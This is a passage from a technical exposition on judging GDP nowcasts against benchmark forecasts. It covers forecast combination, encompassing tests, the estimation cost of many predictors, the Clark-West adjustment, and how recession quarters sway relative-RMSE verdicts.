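| Set G, industrial production | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Relative MSE | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Relative MSE after correction | 0.49 | 0.85 |

More than a third of the extrapolation's four-quarter MSE came from bias and scaling, and with that error removed, the forecasts were only slightly better than the extrapolation. The uncorrected ratios include that error, so they make it look as if the forecasts kept most of their advantage at the longer horizon. Mincer and Zarnowitz suggested that forecasters' outside information, such as surveys of investment plans, is useful mainly over short horizons.

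The uncorrected ratio suits readers who will use the published number as it stands, while the corrected ratio suits those who want to know whether the monthly data contain anything useful.

### Blending the nowcast with its benchmark

Forecasters can also test for added information by averaging the nowcast with the benchmark and checking whether the average is more accurate than the benchmark alone. Bates and Granger (1969) showed with forecasts of airline passenger numbers that a weighted average of two forecasts can have a lower MSE than either. They based the weights on the forecasts' past errors.

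Suppose the nowcast and the benchmark are both unbiased. Let R be the relative RMSE and ρ the correlation between their errors. The weight on the nowcast that minimises the blend's MSE is

w = (1 − ρR) / (1 + R² − 2ρR)

and the blend's MSE, relative to the benchmark's, is

R²(1 − ρ²) / (1 + R² − 2ρR)

For a nowcast with a relative RMSE of 1.1 and an error correlation of 0.3 with the benchmark, the best weight on the nowcast is (1 − 0.33) / (1 + 1.21 − 0.66) = 0.67 / 1.55 = 0.43. The blend's RMSE is 0.84 times the benchmark's, a 16 percent improvement, even though the nowcast's own RMSE is 10 percent higher than the benchmark's.

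The result depends heavily on the correlation. For the same relative RMSE of 1.1:

| Error correlation | Best weight on the nowcast | Relative RMSE, best blend | Relative RMSE, simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The last row shows a hypothetical nowcast that is just the benchmark with random noise added. It has the same ratio as the nowcasts above it but adds no information. A published ratio of 1.1 is therefore not enough to tell whether a nowcast adds information unless the author also reports the correlation between its errors and the benchmark's. In practice, that correlation is likely to be positive, because an unexpected strike or financial crisis pushes both forecasts' errors in the same direction.

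The weight on the nowcast is positive whenever ρ is less than 1/R. This always holds when R is below 1, so an unbiased nowcast that is more accurate than its benchmark always improves the blend. But the improvement may come only from making up for the benchmark's poor use of past GDP.

Forecasters have to estimate the best weights, which often works badly. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes the "forecast combination puzzle", Stock and Watson's name for the repeated finding that simple averages outperform more sophisticated combinations. Graham Elliott says Bates and Granger had already noticed the problem in their original paper. In every row of the table, the simple average is at most 0.03 worse than the best blend, so small mistakes in estimating the weights can cancel the gain. The simple average is also a convenient check because it needs no estimated weights. With a relative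 RMSE of 1.1, it is more accurate than the benchmark as long as the error correlation is below 0.81.

The formulas assume the forecasts are unbiased and the weights add up to one. In *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, Granger and Ramanathan (1984) recommended dropping both assumptions. They estimated the weights by regression, with a constant and no restriction on their sum, and found that this worked better on forecasts of quarterly hog prices, including in periods not used for estimation. The constant removes bias, and the free weights can shrink a forecast whose swings are too large.

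### Encompassing tests

If the best weight on the nowcast is zero, economists say that the benchmark "encompasses" it. Chong and Hendry (1986), in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*, proposed an encompassing test that requires only the forecasts from a model's owners, so it can be used on commercial forecasts and others whose methods are unpublished.

Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, used a regression that can be written, for a nowcast, as

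actual growth = α + β × nowcast + γ × benchmark + error

If β is zero, the nowcast contains no useful information beyond the constant and the benchmark. If γ is zero and β is not, the nowcast already contains all the useful information in the benchmark. If both differ from zero, each contains useful information that the other lacks.

Some earlier tests left out the constant or required the weights to add up to one. Fair and Shiller objected that these restrictions prevent two useless forecasts from both getting a weight of zero, as they should. The constant also guards against the problem with the AR(1) in Karagiannakis's ranking, because a constant-growth forecast duplicates α and so cannot appear to add information, however inaccurate the autoregression is.

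Fair and Shiller also required out-of-sample forecasts, because a model with as many coefficients as observations would otherwise get a weight of 1 in the regression whether or not it was any good.

They applied the test to forecasts of US real GNP growth for 40 quarters, from mid-1976 to mid-1986. Two sets of forecasts came from the commercial forecasters Data Resources (DRI) and Wharton Economic Forecasting Associates (WEFA), and a third came from the survey that the Philadelphia Fed now runs as the Survey of Professional Forecasters. One of the rival methods, which resembled an autoregressive benchmark, forecast each of 17 components of GNP from the component's own past and from past GNP, then added up the forecasts.

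One quarter ahead, the component autoregressions got a weight of about a third when paired with either commercial forecast, and both commercial forecasts had statistically significant weights. Fair and Shiller concluded that the commercial forecasts contained information the autoregressions lacked, and missed only a modest amount of the information in the autoregressions. They added that this advantage was not obvious from the RMSEs.

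When commercial forecasts were compared with Fair's own 133-equation model of the US economy, the results depended on the horizon. One quarter ahead, the model and the commercial forecasts each had information that the other lacked. Four quarters ahead, the commercial forecasts' weights fell to about a third and were no longer significant, while the model's remained large. Fair had an interest in the result, but he and Shiller used the 1976 version of the model. In *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts*, Fair (2018) examined whether DSGE models contained information beyond lagged values, which is the question a relative RMSE against an ARMA benchmark is meant to answer.

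### Reading the weights

A negative weight does not necessarily mean that a forecast is bad. DRI and WEFA had significant negative weights when Fair and Shiller paired them with the survey one quarter ahead, probably because the survey took place later in the quarter. Suppose the best forecast early in the quarter is E, and news by the middle of the quarter changes it to E + N. If only a third of the survey's respondents use the news, the survey's average is E + N/3. Tripling the survey and subtracting twice the early forecast gives

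3 × (E + N/3) − 2 × E = E + N

The early forecast was the best possible forecast at the time, but it gets a weight of −2 in the regression because it corrects the survey for underusing the news. An encompassing test of a nowcast against an older benchmark can produce the same pattern.

An insignificant weight is also ambiguous. When Fair and Shiller put DRI and WEFA in the same regression, neither had a significant weight, because the two forecasts were too similar for 40 quarters of data to separate. Each was clearly useful when paired with the autoregressions, though. A nowcast that gets no significant weight next to the professional consensus may be useless, or it may contain much the same information as the consensus.

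The weights may also change over time. Fair and Shiller pointed out that a model becomes more reliable as its estimation sample grows, and that professional forecasters learn from their mistakes and may already combine their forecasts with those of others. They therefore advised caution in using past weights to combine future forecasts.

### Encompassing tests in short samples

The usual regression test is unreliable when forecast errors do not follow a normal distribution, as Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, showed. GDP errors often don't, since a few recession quarters produce much larger errors than the rest. Harvey and his co-authors offered more robust alternatives. The software documentation for macroforecast's *harvey_newbold_encompassing* describes one that uses only the errors. With b for the benchmark's error and e for the nowcast's, it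 tests whether the average of

d = b × (b − e)

is above zero. For unbiased forecasts, the expected value of d is positive exactly when the nowcast deserves a positive weight in the blend.

In the eight invented quarters used earlier, the values of d add up to 9, of which 6.75 comes from the slump, and average 1.125. The average divided by its standard error is 1.33, below the roughly 1.9 that a one-sided test at the 5 percent level requires with eight quarters. So although the nowcast's relative RMSE is 0.80, the test cannot rule out that it adds no information. With the two forecasts swapped, the values of d add up to zero, so the best blend for those quarters would give the benchmark no weight, even though the benchmark was more accurate in four of them.

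The number of quarters needed for a reliable test depends on how much the nowcast adds. This example uses the earlier nowcast with a relative RMSE of 1.1 and assumes normally distributed errors that are unrelated from quarter to quarter. If the nowcast's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the benchmark's, the test needs about 28 quarters to detect the added information four times out of five. If the correlation is 0.8, it needs about 200 quarters, or 50 years. The best blend would then improve on the benchmark by less than 2 percent, so the forecaster loses little accuracy if the test misses this information. But an author with 25 quarters of data cannot treat an insignificant result as proof that the nowcast adds nothing.

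Early nowcasts are also harder to test. When a forecast is made more than one quarter ahead, its errors overlap from quarter to quarter, and the estimated variance of the average d has to account for the resulting correlation. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the standard estimate of this variance is frequently negative in samples of realistic size. When it is negative, the standard test statistic cannot be calculated.

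## What many predictors cost, and whether they are what helps

Estimation error, like bias, can make a nowcast less accurate than its benchmark even when the nowcast contains information. The forecaster has to estimate many coefficients from few quarters of data, and the errors in those estimates enter every nowcast. With 20 predictors and 30 years of data, these errors can cancel the contribution of the monthly series. When the ratio is below 1, newer data, more series or a better method could each have produced the gain, and a comparison with an ARMA model does not separate their effects.

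### What each coefficient costs

Suppose a forecaster adds predictors unrelated to GDP growth to the ARMA benchmark and estimates their coefficients by ordinary least squares. The true coefficients are zero, but the estimates are not, because in any finite sample each predictor moves a little with growth by chance. Multiplying these estimates by the latest data adds only noise to each new nowcast.

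The added error, as Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, write it, is

extra MSE = σ² × average of trace[Σ (X′X)⁻¹]

Here σ² is the variance that no predictor explains, X is the table of past predictor values and Σ is the predictors' covariance matrix. The term (X′X)⁻¹ measures how imprecise the estimated coefficients are, and Σ converts that imprecision into forecast error. If the predictors are normally distributed and unrelated from quarter to quarter, the average of (X′X)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − k − 1). Multiplying by Σ leaves the identity matrix, whose trace (the sum of its diagonal) is k, so

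extra MSE = σ² × k / (n − k − 1)

With 120 quarters and 20 useless predictors, the extra MSE is 20/99, or 20 percent, so the relative RMSE is 1.10. The earlier rule of thumb, 1/n for each coefficient, gives only 17 percent because it works well only when k is small relative to n.

Useful predictors add estimation error too. If they explain a share s of the remaining variance, the nowcast's MSE is (1 − s)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1), which equals the benchmark's when s = k/(n − 1). With n = 120, twenty predictors must explain 20/119, or 17 percent, of the remaining variance to match the benchmark.

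| Predictors, with 120 quarters | Extra MSE | Relative RMSE if they are useless | Share they must explain to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 1.02 | 4% |
| 20 | 20% | 1.10 | 17% |
| 40 | 51% | 1.23 | 34% |
| 60 | 102% | 1.42 | 50% |
| 100 | 526% | 2.50 | 84% |

The regression mentioned at the start, with 300 coefficients estimated on 318 quarters, would have an RMSE more than four times the benchmark's if its predictors were useless. Real monthly series are correlated over time and GDP has occasional extreme quarters, so these figures are only a guide.

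Suppose the 20 predictors explain 10 percent of the remaining variance. The nowcast's MSE is 0.90 × 1.20 = 1.08, where the factor of 1.20 reflects the error from estimating 20 coefficients on 120 quarters of data, and its relative RMSE is 1.04. The monthly data are informative even though this ratio is above 1. With 400 quarters of data, the same predictors would have a ratio of 0.97.

### Clark and West's adjustment

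Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, devised a correction for this noise. It applies when the benchmark is nested in the nowcasting model, so that setting the extra coefficients to zero turns the model into the benchmark. Let b and e be the errors of the benchmark and the nowcast, as before, and let g be the nowcast minus the benchmark forecast. Then e = b − g, and squaring gives

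b² − e² = 2bg − g²

If the extra predictors are useless, the benchmark's error is unrelated to anything the forecaster knew in advance, including g. The term 2bg then averages about zero, while −g² can only be negative. The nowcast is therefore expected to have the larger MSE, even though the two models would be identical if their coefficients were known. Clark and West remove the g² term:

adjusted difference = b² − (e² − g²) = 2bg

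Since g = b − e, this is 2b(b − e), twice the quantity that Harvey and his co-authors average in their encompassing test. Clark and West acknowledge the equivalence but prefer to describe their procedure as a comparison of MSEs.

The table applies the adjustment to 20 predictors and 120 quarters, with a benchmark MSE of 1.

| Share the predictors explain | Nowcast MSE | Relative RMSE | Average g² | Adjusted nowcast MSE |
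|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 1.04 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 17% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

When the predictors are useless, the adjusted MSE equals the benchmark's, as it should. In the second row, the nowcast does worse than the benchmark, with a ratio of 1.04, but its adjusted MSE is below 1, which correctly indicates that the predictors are informative.

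The adjusted MSE overstates accuracy when the predictors are useful, because g² then contains their signal as well as the noise, and the adjustment removes both. In the last row, the adjusted MSE is 60 percent below the benchmark's, although perfectly known coefficients would have cut the error by only 30 percent. An author can use the adjusted difference to test whether the predictors add information, but should not convert it into a relative RMSE.

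Clark and West divide the average adjusted difference by its standard error and compare the result with 1.282 for a 10 percent test or 1.645 for a 5 percent test. They ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra predictors were useless, so a 10 percent test should have wrongly found them useful about 10 percent of the time. The median rate was about 8 percent with the adjustment and under 1 percent without it. The unadjusted test is so strict that it would also miss many useful predictors.

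The main objection is that people who use a nowcast are affected by its unadjusted error. A finance ministry that relied on the nowcast in the second row would have done better with the benchmark, whatever the test found. Todd Clark made much the same point in *Clark-McCracken test*, a discussion on a statistical software forum. He wrote that if the smaller model is the true one, it should be more accurate in a finite sample and "we should use that one for forecasting". Clark and McCracken's survey *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (2010) describes a similar division in the theory of forecast testing. Tests that follow West (1996) concern models with their true coefficients, while tests that follow Giacomini and White (2006) concern forecasts as people actually make them, including estimation noise.

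The unadjusted ratio is the right measure for deciding whether to use this nowcast in its present form, and the adjusted test is the right one for deciding whether its data are worth further work. In the second row they are, because the blending formula gives a best weight on the nowcast of 0.10/0.28, or 0.35, and the blend's relative RMSE is 0.98.

### Lowering the cost

In this example, putting a weight of 0.35 on the nowcast is the same as multiplying each of the 20 added coefficients by 0.35. Penalised regressions shrink coefficients in a similar way during estimation. Jokubaitis, Celov and Leipus explain in *Sparse structures with LASSO through Principal Components* that shrinkage can improve accuracy because it may reduce forecast variance by more than it increases bias.

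A factor model reduces the number of coefficients instead. Suppose two factors keep 8 of the 10 percentage points that the 20 predictors explain. The increase in MSE from estimating the coefficients falls from 20/99 to 2/117, or 1.7 percent, and the MSE is 0.92 × 1.017 = 0.94. The relative RMSE is 0.97, ignoring any error in estimating the factors. For the same 20 series, the relative RMSE is therefore 1.04 with ordinary regression, 0.98 with shrinkage and 0.97 with factors.

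Factors can also lose useful information, because they are usually built without reference to GDP. Ferrara and Simoni (2020), in *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?*, cite work by Boivin and Ng in which a larger data set can make factor forecasts worse when the noise is correlated across series, or when the factor that predicts the target is prominent in a small data set but minor in a larger one. For example, adding 50 price indices to a data set on production could make the production factor minor.

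Another option is to fit a separate regression for each indicator and average the resulting nowcasts, as Marcellino and Sivec (2021) describe in *Nowcasting GDP Growth in a Small Open Economy*. Each regression has only a few coefficients, and averaging cancels part of the errors in the individual nowcasts. Marcellino and Sivec nowcast Luxembourg's GDP and left out penalised regressions because these needed more computing and their gains over averaging and factor models were not clear-cut.

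With daily or weekly data, even a single series can require many coefficients, since a quarter has about 60 trading days. In *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions*, Corillon, Smeekes and Wilms (2026) arrange the past values of each series in a tree, for example with months at the bottom and quarters above them. Their method lets neighbouring values share one coefficient where the data support it, so a series might enter partly as monthly values and partly as a quarterly average.

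The formula for the forecast error added by extra predictors applies only while there are fewer predictors than observations. Beyond that point, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past observations perfectly. A common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is also what ridge regression approaches as its penalty shrinks to zero. Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo forecast four monthly US series, including inflation and industrial production, adding more and more components to an AR(1). The MSE rose sharply as the number of coefficients neared the number of observations, then fell and levelled off, a pattern known as "double descent".

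A model with far too many coefficients can forecast well if a few strong factors carry the signal and the remaining variation is spread evenly over many weak ones, so that the noise the model absorbs is spread thinly too. But this requires many more series than observations, and the usual economic data sets have 100 to 200 series and 200 to 700 observations. Carriero and colleagues therefore generated artificial copies of the data from a factor model. They proved that, as the number of copies grows, the method becomes a form of ridge regression that gives more weight to past periods whose factors resemble today's. The copies add no information and help through the penalty they create, so the result doesn't justify simply collecting more series.

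### Changing one thing at a time

A typical nowcast differs from its ARMA benchmark in at least three ways. It uses data from the current quarter, many series and a different estimation method. One way to separate the effects of these differences is to build a sequence of forecasts, each with one change from the one before. The ratios below are invented.

| Forecast | What is new | Relative RMSE to ARMA | Ratio to the row above |
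|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA model | | 1.00 | |
| ARMA model plus one timely indicator | Current data | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Small factor model, 12 series | A few more series | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Same factor model, 100 series | Many more series | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Penalised regression, same 100 series | Method | 0.75 | 0.95 |

In the third row, a single factor replaces the indicator in the regression, so the number of estimated coefficients stays the same. The ratios in the last column multiply to the overall 0.75. On Geweke's logarithmic scale, where successive gains add up, the single indicator accounts for 44 percent of the total gain and the 88 extra series for 4 percent. Reporting only the overall ratio would make it easy to credit the gain to big data.

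The comparison is valid only if every row covers the same quarters, nowcast dates and data vintages. The result also depends on the order of the steps. Adding 88 series may not improve a factor model's forecasts, while a penalised regression may pick out the three that matter. The improvement would then be attributed to the last step, even though the extra series supplied the information. Running both methods on both data sets avoids this problem. It takes four forecasts instead of three and shows whether the extra series help each method.

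Few studies report a full ladder, but several report parts of one. Karagiannakis's ranking includes the last step, or something close to it. Relative to the AR(1), a factor model had an RMSE ratio of 0.745 and the best method had 0.707, so the best method improved on the factor model by about 5 percent.

### Google searches beside official data

Ferrara and Simoni tested whether Google searches improve nowcasts of euro area GDP growth once official data are available. They used 1,776 weekly series on search volumes by topic in six countries, and only two official series, industrial production and the European Commission's index of business and consumer sentiment. The test covered nine quarters, from the start of 2014 to the start of 2016, and they estimated the models on 35 to 43 past quarters.

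They ranked the Google series by correlation with GDP growth, kept the highest-ranked ones, and estimated the coefficients with ridge regression. They fitted a separate model for each of the quarter's 13 weeks, using only the data available by that week. The first sentiment figure arrives in week 5 and the first industrial production figure in week 11. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points of quarterly growth.

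| Week of the quarter | Official data only | Official data and Google | Ratio | Ratio in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.181 | 0.236 | 1.31 | 1.14 |
| 9 | 0.190 | 0.202 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 11 | 0.193 | 0.213 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 13 | 0.202 | 0.209 | 1.03 | 0.81 |

In week 5, a single sentiment figure gave a lower error than all the Google series together. The RMSE with Google data alone was 0.289, and adding the Google series to the sentiment figure raised the error by 31 percent. Ferrara and Simoni conclude that Google data no longer improve the nowcast once official data arrive.

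The last column comes from a second test, which used the original data vintages, the actual release calendar and the latest GDP figure where one was available. Google data still raised the error in weeks 5 and 9 but cut it by 31 percent in week 11 and 19 percent in week 13. Ferrara and Simoni mention week 11 as a puzzling exception and do not discuss week 13. The official-only model's error rose from 0.237 to 0.328 between weeks 9 and 11, just as industrial production became available, so the apparent gain from Google data may reflect instability in that model. In the first test, too, the official-only model became slightly less accurate as more official data arrived. With nine quarters, one or two unusual ones could produce either result.

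Ferrara and Simoni recommend Google data for the first four weeks, when there are no official data on the quarter, because the errors were "reasonable", at 0.28 to 0.30. But a forecaster in week 1 also knows past GDP growth, and the paper's tables contain no ARMA or constant-growth forecast for those weeks, so the recommendation has weak support.

Selecting series first also reduced the error. Without the initial selection, ridge regression on all 1,776 series and the official data had an RMSE of 0.447 in week 1 and 0.311 in week 13, compared with 0.279 and 0.209 with selection. In the six quarters of the 2008–09 recession, the ranking reversed. In week 5, the official data alone had an RMSE of 1.35. Adding the selected Google series raised it to 1.70, while adding all of them lowered it to 0.72, so whether Google data appeared to help in that recession depended on the method.

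### A hundred series or a dozen

Carriero, Galvão and Kapetanios (2019) made the widest comparison of large and medium-sized data sets in *A comprehensive evaluation of macroeconomic forecasting methods*. They forecast growth and inflation in seven developed economies, from one quarter to two years ahead, with four classes of model. This produced 2,976 comparisons of relative accuracy. They then regressed these results on the horizon, country, type of model, number of predictors and evaluation period. Much like the ladder, the regressions estimate the effect of adding predictors while holding the other features fixed.

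Models with many predictors did not outperform models with 13 or 14 hand-picked ones. Among methods for large data sets, factor models and averages of single-predictor regressions did better than Bayesian vector autoregressions. This is strong evidence against assuming that more series help, but it has two limits. People who pick 13 predictors by hand know which series have been useful in the past, including during the test period, which makes the small models look better than they would have at the time. The horizons also start at one quarter ahead, whereas a nowcaster might value a large data set mainly for the few series that come out early.

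An older survey of published results, *How good are dynamic factor models at forecasting output and inflation?*, found a small advantage for large data sets. Factor models tended to outperform small models but did slightly worse than other methods that can use many series. *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, a working paper from Chile's central bank, gives stronger evidence for large data sets. Machine learning models with many predictors forecast US inflation systematically more accurately than the benchmarks, and random forests did best. The paper attributes the forests' success to how they select variables and possibly to nonlinear relations between inflation and past economic data. Both explanations concern the method, so the result does not show that a random forest needs all the series.

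Adding data can also add observations without adding coefficients. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025) nowcasts euro area GDP from a panel of countries and finds that including the smaller ones improves accuracy, though they make up little of the total. In a panel regression, the countries share coefficients, so each added country raises n while k stays the same, and the error from estimating the coefficients falls. The smaller countries may also help because of their timing, since Belgium, for instance, publishes better and earlier business surveys than most. A forecaster would need a version with Belgium as the only small country to tell how much of the gain comes from that.

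### The same series with another method

*Machine Learning Time Series Regressions with an Application to Nowcasting* (Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas, 2020) came closest to a full step-by-step comparison of models. It nowcasts US GDP growth for the 62 quarters from early 2002 to mid-2017, using 15 years of past data, as they stood at the time, for each nowcast. The benchmark was an AR(1), and the target was BEA's first estimate.

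Their method is the sparse-group LASSO, whose penalty treats all the monthly values of one series as a group. They also reduce the number of coefficients by describing the weights on a series' past 12 months with a smooth curve with four coefficients. For 34 economic series, this means 136 coefficients instead of 408, still more than twice the 60 quarters available for estimation.

They first compared the method with the New York Fed's factor model on nearly the same 34 series. They then added 8 financial series and 76 series that track how much attention newspapers gave to different topics, and ran several standard methods on all 118.

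| Method and data | Two months before quarter-end | One month before | Quarter-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed factor model, its own series | 0.946 | 0.805 | 0.708 |
| Sparse-group LASSO, 34 series | 0.739 | 0.725 | 0.701 |
| Sparse-group LASSO, 118 series | 0.779 | 0.672 | 0.696 |
| Ridge regression, 118 series | 0.918 | 0.940 | 0.939 |
| Ordinary LASSO, 118 series | 0.996 | 1.044 | 1.014 |
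| Regression on principal components, 118 series | 0.982 | 1.028 | 0.988 |

The first two rows show the effect of the method. Two months before the end of the quarter, the sparse-group LASSO's RMSE was 22 percent lower than the factor model's. The gap was 10 percent a month later and 1 percent at quarter-end. The better method helped most when there were few data on the current quarter, and it made almost no difference once three months of data had arrived.

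The second and third rows show that adding 84 series raised the error by 5 percent at the earliest date, cut it by 7 percent at the middle date and changed it by less than 1 percent at the last. The 7 percent gain may also come from timing. Babii and colleagues used the economic series with a one-month delay but the news series without any, so one month before quarter-end the news covered February while the economic data stopped in January. Adding the news therefore gave the model both more series and more recent data. Most of the gain came during the 2008 financial crisis, when a month's delay hurt accuracy especially badly.

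The last four rows show that a ratio near 1 can be misleading. One month before quarter-end, the same 118 series had ratios from 0.67 to 1.04, depending on the method. Someone who tried only the ordinary LASSO would have concluded that these series predicted GDP less accurately than past GDP alone. The table does not show which part of the sparse-group method made the difference, because the standard methods lacked both the group penalty and the smooth weighting curve. Babii and colleagues separated the two in their simulations, where adding the curve to an ordinary LASSO greatly improved it in small samples and adding the group penalty improved it further.

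The median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters had a ratio of 0.639 one month before quarter-end, slightly lower than any model's, so the best method with the most series was only about as accurate as a panel of economists.

Comparing forecasts with and without a group of series shows whether the series improve one particular nowcast, but it does not directly test whether they contain information that the other series lack. The standard Granger causality test does, but it relies on ordinary least squares, which fails when there are more coefficients than quarters. A penalised regression can handle that many coefficients, but the penalty pulls the estimates towards zero, so the usual standard errors are wrong. *High-Dimensional Granger Causality Tests with an Application to VIX and News* (Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas, 2019) corrects the estimates for this bias and adjusts the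 standard errors for errors that are correlated over time. A forecaster can then test one series, or a whole group such as all the news topics, while controlling for all the others. The paper applies the test to financial news and the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility. The test uses the data the model was estimated on, so a significant result shows that a relation existed but does not guarantee a more accurate nowcast.

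Two studies from 2026 also compare methods on a fixed set of series. In one, the double-descent study, Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo compared their augmented model with a standard factor model on all the series in two widely used US data sets. The augmented model was more accurate for 92 to 99 percent of the monthly targets and 96 to 99 percent of the quarterly ones. The improvements were modest at short horizons and grew with the horizon, so the method helps least at the horizons closest to a nowcast. An ARMA ratio would have combined this improvement with any gain the factor model had already made over the ARMA benchmark.

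Brini and Seregina (2026), in *A Nonlinear Target-Factor Model with Attention Mechanism for Mixed-Frequency Data*, built a factor model from a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The model learns which series and which past months to weight most heavily. In simulations with nonlinear relations, it outperformed the linear methods. On 13 quarterly US targets, with 48 monthly and quarterly series, they describe it only as "competitive with established benchmarks". The real data may contain little nonlinearity, or too few quarters to estimate it.

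## How the evaluation window changes the verdict

In Babii and colleagues' study, newspaper data improved nowcasts most during the 2008 financial crisis, and many other nowcasts have low relative RMSEs because of a few such quarters. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so including or excluding one deep recession in the evaluation window can reverse the verdict on a nowcast.

### One nowcast over four windows

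Siliverstovs compared the New York Fed's weekly nowcasts with the AR(2) and with a historical-mean forecast, which predicts that growth in each quarter will equal the average since 1970. He split the results into expansions and recessions using the recession dates set by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). His main results use BEA's second estimate as the truth. He published relative MSEs, and the table gives their square roots.

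| Quarters in the window | 20 weeks before release | 10 weeks before | Week of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansions between 2002 and 2019 (65 quarters) | 1.31 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| Financial crisis, late 2007 to mid-2009 (7 quarters) | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| All of 2002–2019 (72 quarters) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2002 to mid-2020 (74 quarters) | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

In expansions, the nowcast was less accurate than the historical mean until about four weeks before the release, and about as accurate after that. But over all of 2002–2019, the nowcast's RMSE in the release week was 33 percent lower than the historical mean's.

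The ratio for a whole window is a weighted average, provided one works with MSEs:

relative MSE = w × relative MSE in recessions + (1 − w) × relative MSE in expansions

The weight w is the recessions' share of the benchmark's total squared error, which can be much larger than their share of the quarters. From 2002 to 2019, the historical mean's squared errors add up to 344, of which the seven crisis quarters contributed 201. Those quarters were 10 percent of the window but had a weight of 58 percent. In the release week, the relative MSE was 0.078 in the crisis and 0.978 in expansions, so the weighted average is 0.58 × 0.078 + 0.42 × 0.978, or 0.45. Its square root is the relative RMSE of 0.67 in the table. The nowcast reduced the total squared error by 188, and 185 of that came from the crisis quarters.

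The autoregression had the same weakness in expansions, when its MSE was 12 percent higher than the historical mean's at the earliest date and 19 percent higher in the last twelve weeks. It was still more accurate over 2002–2019 as a whole, because its forecasts fell during the crisis while the historical mean hardly moved. For this reason Siliverstovs preferred the mean as the benchmark. His choice matters most in expansions, where the nowcast's relative RMSE in the release week is 0.90 against the AR(2) and 0.99 against the mean.

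The verdict for expansions also depends on which GDP figures are used to measure the errors. In the release week, the nowcast's RMSE relative to that of the historical mean is 0.95 against BEA's first estimate and 1.03 against the September 2020 figures. The two forecasts therefore seem to have been about equally accurate in expansions, even when almost all the quarter's data were available.

### Plotting the gain quarter by quarter

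Siliverstovs used two plots to find out which quarters produce a ratio. Welch and Goyal introduced the first in 2008, in a study of stock returns. For each quarter, the forecaster squares both errors and subtracts the benchmark's from the nowcast's. The plot shows the running total of these differences. For the eight invented quarters used earlier, it works like this:

| Quarter | Nowcast's squared error | Benchmark's squared error | Difference | Running total |
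|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 9 | 20.25 | −11.25 | −7.75 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.25 | −1.25 | −9.00 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −9.00 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −9.00 |

The line rises when the nowcast's squared error is larger than the benchmark's and falls when it is smaller. A nowcast with a small but real advantage would produce a steady downward slope. Here the line rises for four quarters, drops sharply in the slump and then barely moves, so one quarter decides the result. The final total of −9 is the nowcast's summed squared error of 16 minus the benchmark's 25.

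The drawback of this plot is that it measures differences in squared percentage points, so a quarter like the second of 2020 makes everything else look flat. The plot also doesn't show the relative RMSE itself. Siliverstovs therefore devised a second one, which recalculates the ratio as quarters enter one at a time, starting with those in which the two squared errors were closest. He ordered the quarters this way within expansions first, then within the financial crisis, then within the two pandemic quarters. With the slump in quarter 5 as the only recession, the invented data give:

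| Quarter added | Nowcast's sum so far | Benchmark's sum so far | Relative RMSE so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.25 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.50 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.50 | 1.55 |
| 6 | 7 | 4.75 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 16 | 25 | 0.80 |

The ratio is 1.21 over all the expansion quarters and 0.80 once the slump is added. In Siliverstovs's plots, the last point of each group is likewise the ratio for an ordinary window. For nowcasts made 20 weeks ahead, these points are 1.31 after the expansions, 1.08 after the crisis and 0.97 after the pandemic quarters. The points in between depend on the sorting. Quarters in which the nowcast and the benchmark perform almost equally are added first, so the line starts near 1 and makes its biggest jumps late in each group. It therefore doesn't show how the nowcast's performance changed over time.

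At 20 weeks, the nowcast was more accurate than the historical mean only because of the second quarter of 2020. Its forecasts in early March 2020 gave no sign of a severe recession, but being slightly less wrong about that quarter was enough to change the verdict. If one forecast misses by 33 points and another by 31, their squared errors differ by 128. Over all 65 expansion quarters, the nowcast's total squared error at 20 weeks exceeded the historical mean's by 103.

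### The pandemic quarters by hand

The benchmark can also make the ratio misleading, as in 2020. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Third Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate)* (2020) reported growth at an annual rate of 33.1 percent in the third quarter, after a fall of 31.4 percent in the second. Earlier that year, BEA had estimated growth at −5.0 percent for the first quarter and, in its first estimate, −32.9 percent for the second. For the fourth quarter, the table uses the revised figure of 4.6 percent from *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a series in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database.

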